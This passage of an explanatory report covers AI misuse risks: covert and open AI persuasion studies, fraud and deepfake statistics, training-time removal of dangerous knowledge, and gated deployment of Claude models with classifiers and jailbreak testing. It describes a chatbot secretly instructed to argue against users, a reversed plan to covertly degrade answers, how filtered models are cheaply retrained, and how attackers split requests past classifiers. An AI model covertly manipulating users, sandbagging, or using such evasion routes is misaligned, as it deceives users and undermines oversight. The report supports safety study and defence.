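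Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people rated their views again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

### From one conversation to a population

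A message changes someone's mind only if they receive it and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Experiments that pay people to discuss politics ensure that participants receive the message, so they mostly measure whether participants accept it.

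Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

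Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

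One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations.

But the rarity of hidden arguments cannot explain the whole gap. Among people who received them, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion, and the hidden mentions came to a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

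Timing probably explains some of the rest. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the hidden remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect of the hidden remarks was 0.099 standard deviations. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

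People exposed to the hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably change more minds but would also be easier to catch. Outsiders could test for this kind of manipulation by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

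As a rough estimate, if 5% of voters have a conversation as persuasive as the open one, a 21-point shift among them moves the overall vote by about 1 point. If only about 14% of the effect lasts until election day, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the overall shift is 0.15 points. If the rival campaign reaches just as many people, the two campaigns' effects may largely cancel out. But the effect of a conversation the night before the election has no time to fade, and 1 point is enough to decide a close race.

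### What the persuasion studies cannot show about elections

Neither study measured votes or turnout in a real election. Opinions on basic income are also easier to change than most, since few Americans have fixed views on it and politicians seldom discuss it. Opinions of well-known candidates are probably harder to change. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is still more than strategists expect from a typical advertisement. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements. Both results come from people who took part in a study,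 so they give little indication of how many voters would choose to have such a conversation.

Few people currently seem to discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. The people who do raise politics probably already follow it closely and rarely change their minds.

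A determined company could have a larger effect than the hidden-persuasion study measured. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained, did not train the model to be more persuasive, and ran the study for eight weeks, whereas people may use the same assistant for years. A company could also slant answers on many subjects at once, although this would give auditors more to find. On current evidence, a government worried about elections should give at least as much attention to who can reach voters as to how persuasive the models are.

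### Fraud

Fraudsters can already reach enough people, since they contact victims directly and need only a few to respond. In its report on 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Criminals used AI to create fake profiles, identity documents and copies of people's voices. Reported losses from all internet crime were $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), so the AI-related share was about 4%.

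SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor because many victims don't realise that a criminal used AI. That is reasonable as a count of losses to frauds that involved AI, but not as a minimum for the harm AI caused, since some of these criminals would have stolen the money anyway. For investment scams, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses was confirmed as AI-assisted. It takes this as a sign that most victims can't recognise AI, though it could also mean that most of these scams didn't need AI.

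Restricting the leading models would probably do little about phishing, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and disinformation. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing power needed for such campaigns, using past cases to set their scale. Nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware, and ten older graphics chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for any of them. The estimates assume fairly small models, which may not always be good enough. But small models are improving quickly. The size needed for a given score on one set of tests fell about tenfold in a year.

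Teaching people to spot fakes has limits too. Puri cites experiments in which people identified fake images and synthetic voices only about 60% of the time, compared with around 50% for guessing. Those fakes came from small models that are now several years old.

Checks by banks avoid this problem, because a bank can delay an unusual payment without knowing whether the voice on the telephone was real. The FBI's success in freezing stolen money, mentioned earlier, suggests that fast action works, but those cases were reported in time, so the share recovered across all fraud must be much lower. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. This protects victims and gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. But it does not recover the money from the criminals, so a high reimbursement rate would not prove that fraud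 had become less profitable.

### Sexual image abuse

Sexual image abuse is harder for society to absorb than fraud, because a bank can return stolen money but nobody can make classmates forget a picture. The tools are also hard to withdraw, and Puri notes that copies of the DeepNude application still circulate. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists high-school students making such images of girls and women among the harms already happening.

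The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal limits how far an image spreads after publication, but the victim has to find it first, and it can spread through a school in less than 48 hours. The removal requirement also does little about images that people share in private messages.

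Criminal penalties may deter this abuse better than they deter fraud, because the offender is often someone the victim knows. They are less useful against an anonymous stranger who threatens to publish an image unless the victim pays.

A useful measure of a law's success would compare how long images stay online, how often they reappear, and how many people report being victims before and after it takes effect. The number of images removed or people convicted would be a poor measure, since both could rise simply because there was more abuse.

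### How experts rate sectors and groups

No comparable incident data exist for most kinds of AI harm, so researchers have also asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven groups were to each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

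The experts rated the information, finance and national security sectors as the most vulnerable overall. They were especially concerned about disinformation in the information sector, fraud in finance, and weapons and cyberattacks in national security. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts received lower ratings, typically 2 or 3.

AI users and members of the public affected by AI without necessarily using it received typical ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers mostly received 3 or 4, and suppliers of computing power and data received 2 for most risks. The experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for reducing the risks. The people most exposed to harm are therefore often not those who can do most to reduce it, just as a fraud victim has no control over the bank's checks.

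The experts also estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued, and a 12% chance if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did more than $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold.

These ratings are useful for deciding where to look first, but they are opinions rather than measurements. Some of the 24 risks concern accidents rather than misuse. Saeri and colleagues defined a group's vulnerability as its exposure to AI and how much it would suffer if something went wrong, but not how well it would recover. A bank may face constant attacks and still be robust if it can reverse most of the losses. The experts agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings for groups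 but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

### Why a ranking needs a place and a date

A single rating for finance covers both a large bank that monitors payments around the clock and a small lender with one part-time IT technician. A single rating also hides differences between countries. Freezing a stolen payment within hours requires banks that cooperate and police who respond quickly. A country with few engineers may take much longer to restore its electricity after a cyberattack. The studies of persuasion come from Britain and the United States, and their results may not hold where people have fewer independent sources of news.

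Robustness also changes over time. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. This is encouraging, but cars had been common for decades by then, and AI capabilities are spreading much faster.

The ranking also changes as models improve. In an early contest, an AI system could not match professional debaters, but by 2026 AI was beating world champions in text conversations. A harmless capability can become dangerous within a year or two because models get better at it or because it no longer requires expensive computers. Any list of the capabilities that most need restricting should therefore include the country it applies to and the date it was last checked.

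A developer can set different limits in different countries for a model it runs on its own servers, but not for an open-weight model. If it decides that an open-weight model is safe to release because American banks and hospitals are well prepared, it also makes that decision for countries whose banks and hospitals are not.

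## Keeping a dangerous ability out of a model during training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that wants to limit what such a model can do has to act before release, and training is the earliest opportunity. Limiting a model during training can also help when the model stays on a company's servers, because a user who gets past the filters will reach a less dangerous model.

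Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Researchers call its prediction error the loss. The loss is low on text about subjects the model has learned well. In post-training, developers use smaller amounts of chosen material and practice tasks to make the model a useful assistant and train it to refuse harmful requests. Users of an open-weight model can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text.

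Developers can remove whole documents from the pretraining data, hide individual tokens, or confine what the model learns about a subject to a part of the network that they later delete. After pretraining, they can try to make the model unlearn the subject, or leave certain tasks out of its later training. Ideally, researchers judge a method by comparing the model with one trained normally and measuring how much worse it is at the dangerous subject and at everything else.

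### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but fairly harmless facts.

Their filter had two steps. First, a program searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept every document with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total. A small language model then read the remaining documents and estimated whether each was really about the dangerous subject. Because most documents never reached the second step, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document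 the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a test in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this added test. The filter also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

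They also tried to teach the model false biology by training it on documents that another AI had rewritten to contain errors. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a much smaller effect. They targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document, and they removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

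(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, code or prose. But even the unfiltered model scored barely above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows enough to be dangerous. Chen and colleagues described the models only as medium-sized.

They had also compared six classifiers. A large model with written instructions about what to flag did best on their test documents. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the weapons score of the model trained on that data rose slightly. They suspect that the AI-written test documents were too different from real ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its test score alone and also has to train a model on the filtered data.

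Companies filter training data but disclose little about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that found one form of filtering ineffective on this model. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had filtered, how much, and how it had checked the result.

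### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text, and it can miss a few useful sentences about a dangerous subject in a document about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

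A small classifier marked each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides because "virus" could refer to an illness or to malicious software. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them in the input.

The second version worked best. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps were wider for larger models. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and one model's reply to a user described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models did slightly worse in biology but showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

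A model that has never seen a subject can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model generalised poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

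Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but Rathi and Radford found that this makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the network

The labels that mark training documents as dangerous are often inaccurate. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that the hazardous-biology filter built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant. Shilov and colleagues tested an alternative that still works when many dangerous documents are unlabeled. It builds on the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which steers what a model learns from chosen data into a chosen part of the network.

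Each text a model reads during training changes its parameters slightly. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the parameters for the dangerous subject and then treat the training text in three ways:

1. Text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved parameters.
2. While the model reads text labelled safe, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
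3. Unlabelled text can change any part of the network.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about the subject.

Dangerous text without a label still mostly changes the reserved part, because the network has already begun to store the subject there. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, the training data included 144 million Spanish tokens without a label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

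They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7% of the text. For any given level of general knowledge, the method removed more biology knowledge than either of two document filters, one that dropped only the biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 5–6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

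A single training run produces two models this way, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. But Shilov and colleagues used models that were tiny by current standards, and they measured only loss. They didn't test whether the method would stop a large model from helping with a dangerous task.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. The developer supplies text on the subject to remove and on subjects to keep. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a leading method from 2024, then trains the model a little further so that text on the unwanted subject produces random activity inside the network, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before. Circuit breaking, another method from 2024, similarly redirects the network's activity when it processes harmful text.

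On ordinary tests, unlearning can look as good as filtering. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model rated each answer separately. Later tests showed how shallow the removal was. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

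| How they had removed biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to reserved parameters | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Rathi and Radford found the same weakness in their largest models. The model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to recover its medical ability as the one unlearned with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. As the models grew, RMU lost its resistance to retraining faster than any kind of filtering did.

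Unlearning can also fail by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special focus on biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. A company that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

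### How long the removal lasts

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost an attacker less than $100 in computing, provided they have suitable text and know how to train a model.

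Getting suitable text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless material, cost over $200,000 to make. Collecting truly dangerous material could take more money and rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how good the material would need to be.

For some biological models, however, the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. Researchers use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and usually release them with open weights. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as ordinary models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.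 For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

The filter was therefore fairly precise, but its effect did not last. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. Larger models cost more to retrain, and in this experiment they also needed more retraining as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford had found that larger language models needed proportionally less, so it is too early to assume that removal will become more or less durable as models grow.

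Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 is compatible with these low costs because it measures how slowly a model learns medicine from text that hardly mentions it. But someone who wants to restore the ability can train the model on the missing text.

Removal is therefore most useful against the opportunists described earlier, who are unlikely to have the skill or patience to retrain a model. It would do little to stop a well-funded group with its own machine learning engineers. It could also fail against opportunists if someone else retrained the model and shared the result.

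### Information that the user supplies

A model that was never trained on a subject can still answer questions about it using text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, so combining it with filtering partly fixed this weakness. None of the defences worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

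O'Brien and colleagues argue that the uplift from this is probably limited, since a person who can find a document can also read it. That argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and combine them into a plan. Their test gave the model the answer, so it did not measure this harder task. As models get better at research, they will depend less on what they learned in training, so filtering will probably protect less.

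Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also makes misuse easier to detect when the model runs on a company's own servers. As Rathi and Radford point out, the model has to look things up and reason through a problem at length, which gives monitoring systems more chances to notice misuse. The company could also give trusted users a database of the missing material. Neither benefit applies to an open-weight model on someone's own computer, where nobody is monitoring and the user can supply any document.

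### Leaving out practice on cyber tasks

Besides using filtering and unlearning to limit a model's knowledge, a developer can limit a skill by not letting the model practise it. In post-training, companies often give a model tasks such as fixing a program and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The developer can leave out tasks that involve breaking into computers and keep ordinary programming tasks. The model still retains whatever it learned about hacking in pretraining, along with any general skill that carries over to hacking.

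Anthropic has tried to shape the cyber abilities of several Claude models in 2026. Its first attempt went further than leaving tasks out of training. According to ITPro, the company said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to weaken them more than the model's other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, but it was also less capable in general, so this comparison cannot show whether the efforts worked.

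With Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the company took the simpler approach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that it "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, compares both with the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
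| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to take control of a program. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source software and has to find a flaw and exploit it, without hints about where it is. The Firefox test and ExploitBench measure how well the model exploits known flaws in web browsers. CyScenarioBench simulates longer attacks with several stages.

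Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic also sees this pattern in the Firefox results, where Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But in the Firefox test the model starts with crashes that an earlier model had already discovered, so OSS-Fuzz is much better evidence about finding flaws.

Opus 5 produced 31% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz figure is based on the smallest counts, 4 exploits against 13.

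### Why this profile could favour defenders

A program's owner can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, but an attacker needs a working exploit. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them therefore helps defenders more than attackers. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws in about 660 of the 830 targets. The owners could have started fixing all of these flaws, while an attacker with the same model would have had only four complete exploits.

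That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because many crashes can't be exploited. An attacker could also use Opus 5 to find a flaw and then write the exploit alone or with another model. Defenders sometimes need exploits too, such as to prove to a busy software company that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Leaving out the practice would also remove some of this legitimate use.

The advantage also depends on the type of attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly protected networks once it had access. It completed one simulated attack on a company in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-protected network, its best attempt got one step further than any earlier model had, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

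These networks had common weaknesses, such as old software and reused passwords, and nobody was actively defending them. An attacker may not need new exploits to attack a network like this. Opus 5 being worse than Mythos 5 at attacking web browsers is therefore little reassurance to a small company with poor security.

### Did leaving out the training cause the gap?

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the gap in exploitation as deliberate. Leaving out the training may well have contributed, since models usually get better at tasks they are trained on, but the published scores can't show how much.

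The scores of Anthropic's other models suggest that general ability has a large effect. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had deliberate cyber training, but Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had also not optimised for cyber tasks, produced none. If general improvement can raise the count from 2 to 99, it could also explain why Mythos 5 reached 132. Mythos 5 was also ahead in biology research, even though the training choice Anthropic announced for Opus 5 concerned only cyber tasks.

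The difference between finding and exploiting flaws could also come from how hard the tasks are. Two students may get the same mark on an easy exam and very different marks on a hard one, even if they took the same classes. Writing a complete exploit is harder than causing a crash, so a slightly weaker model would probably fall behind on exploits first.

Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz and Firefox. This is further evidence of a gap, but its cause is just as uncertain.

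A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with cyber tasks and one without, and keep everything else the same. The experiments on data filtering used this kind of comparison. The test would be expensive to run on a leading model, but a company could run it on smaller ones. It should also measure ordinary programming ability, to find out how much the restriction affects legitimate users.

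Leaving practice out of training did not keep the ability low. On the Firefox test, complete exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. Anthropic attributes this increase to greater general capability. A company that relies on this method therefore has to test each new model, even if its training policy has not changed.

### Which abilities a developer can remove

Keeping a dangerous ability out of a model works best when the ability depends on precise knowledge that appears in few documents and that few people need for anything else. Parts of virology fit this description. Most users will never ask how to modify a virus, and a model doesn't need to know that to explain how vaccines work.

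Even so, a developer has to check each part of a subject separately. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out viral proteins, most of the loss in predicting the effects of mutations was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. An average score for "virology" could therefore hide that a filter had almost no effect on the virus the developer was worried about.

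Behaviour is harder to filter out than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised facts, so there is little for a filter to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

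Skills that grow out of general ability are probably the hardest to remove. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing it both require understanding how the program works, so a filter strict enough to remove hacking would probably remove a lot of useful programming too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. Phishing and political persuasion look even harder to remove, since both depend mainly on writing well.

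Mistakes in filtering are also slow to fix. A company can adjust a classifier in an afternoon, but if it filtered out something useful from the training data, it has to train the model further to put it back, and if it missed something dangerous, it may have to repeat the pretraining. Filtering is therefore best suited to subjects where the worst misuse would be catastrophic and ordinary users would lose little. Biological weapons are the clearest case, especially for open-weight models, where other safeguards are easy to remove.

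It is still uncertain whether filtering will work in the largest models. O'Brien, Rathi, Shilov and their colleagues tested it on language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues (2026) in which filtering's effect on the unwanted subject kept growing with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Developers of much larger models should therefore test what a model can do after retraining and when given documents on the subject, rather than assume that filtering its training data has made it safe.

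## Blocking an ability for most users and opening it to vetted ones

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave a dangerous ability in the model, check what people ask for, and decide who gets a full answer. This approach suits skills such as hacking, which are hard to separate from ordinary programming during training.

On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strict limits on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic lifted some of those limits in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of approved organisations.

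### The path of a request

Safety classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for signs of misuse. If they flag a request, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who build software on Anthropic's models can choose between this fallback and a plain refusal.

Checking every request with a large model would be slow and expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-step check in Claude Opus 5, released in July. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges both the request and the answer. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless.

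A fallback model reduces the harm from wrongly flagging a request. A student whose harmless question gets flagged still receives an answer from a good but weaker model. An attacker also gets the weaker model's help, so that model needs its own safeguards. paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model.

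Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a plan to secretly make its answers less effective when users asked for help building advanced AI. In the system card (the company's report on a model's testing), Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic reversed the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Hidden limits are harder for attackers to work around, but honest users can't tell a deliberately bad answer from an ordinary mistake.

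### What Fable 5 blocked

The visible classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Distillation matters for misuse because the new model may have no safeguards.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
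| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Blocked until the company has better controls on who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Many allowed, but a large share blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating a break-in | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

In penetration testing, a company hires someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses, so the work looks like a real attack.

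Anthropic blocks part of the third category on purpose. It calls this a safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more attacks that look almost harmless, but it also blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

The biology block was even broader, with Fable 5 passing most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, and beat specialised protein models without any specific training for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help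 someone design a dangerous virus.

### How well the safeguards held in tests

In Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the tests show only that the classifiers detect obvious attacks.

Other tests looked at jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner combined them with publicly known jailbreaks. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

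If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 330 hours, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours (e^(−1000/330) ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore reasonable evidence that testers like these would need more than 330 hours on average, or about eight working weeks, to find one. That would deter most opportunists, but a well-funded criminal group could pay for that much work, and its members might be more skilled than the testers.

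Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could notice and stop them before anyone used them at scale, but it did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. It needed records to do this, because an attacker can split a project into many requests that each look harmless. So it began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

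This was a problem for firms that handle confidential information. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer's staff do any human review by default. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no retention. Anthropic thus relaxed one safeguard before its replacement was available, although large, known companies are probably among the less likely sources of misuse.

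### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

Eight weeks of delay is useful only if it makes attackers give up or get caught. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, the developer pays a red team, testers who play the attackers, to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts the result into a model of uplift, which estimates how far this extra effort would discourage misuse.

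In a simplified version with invented numbers, 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without the AI model and a 2% chance with its full help. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes three weeks, and experts estimate that only 10 of the 100 people would persist that long.

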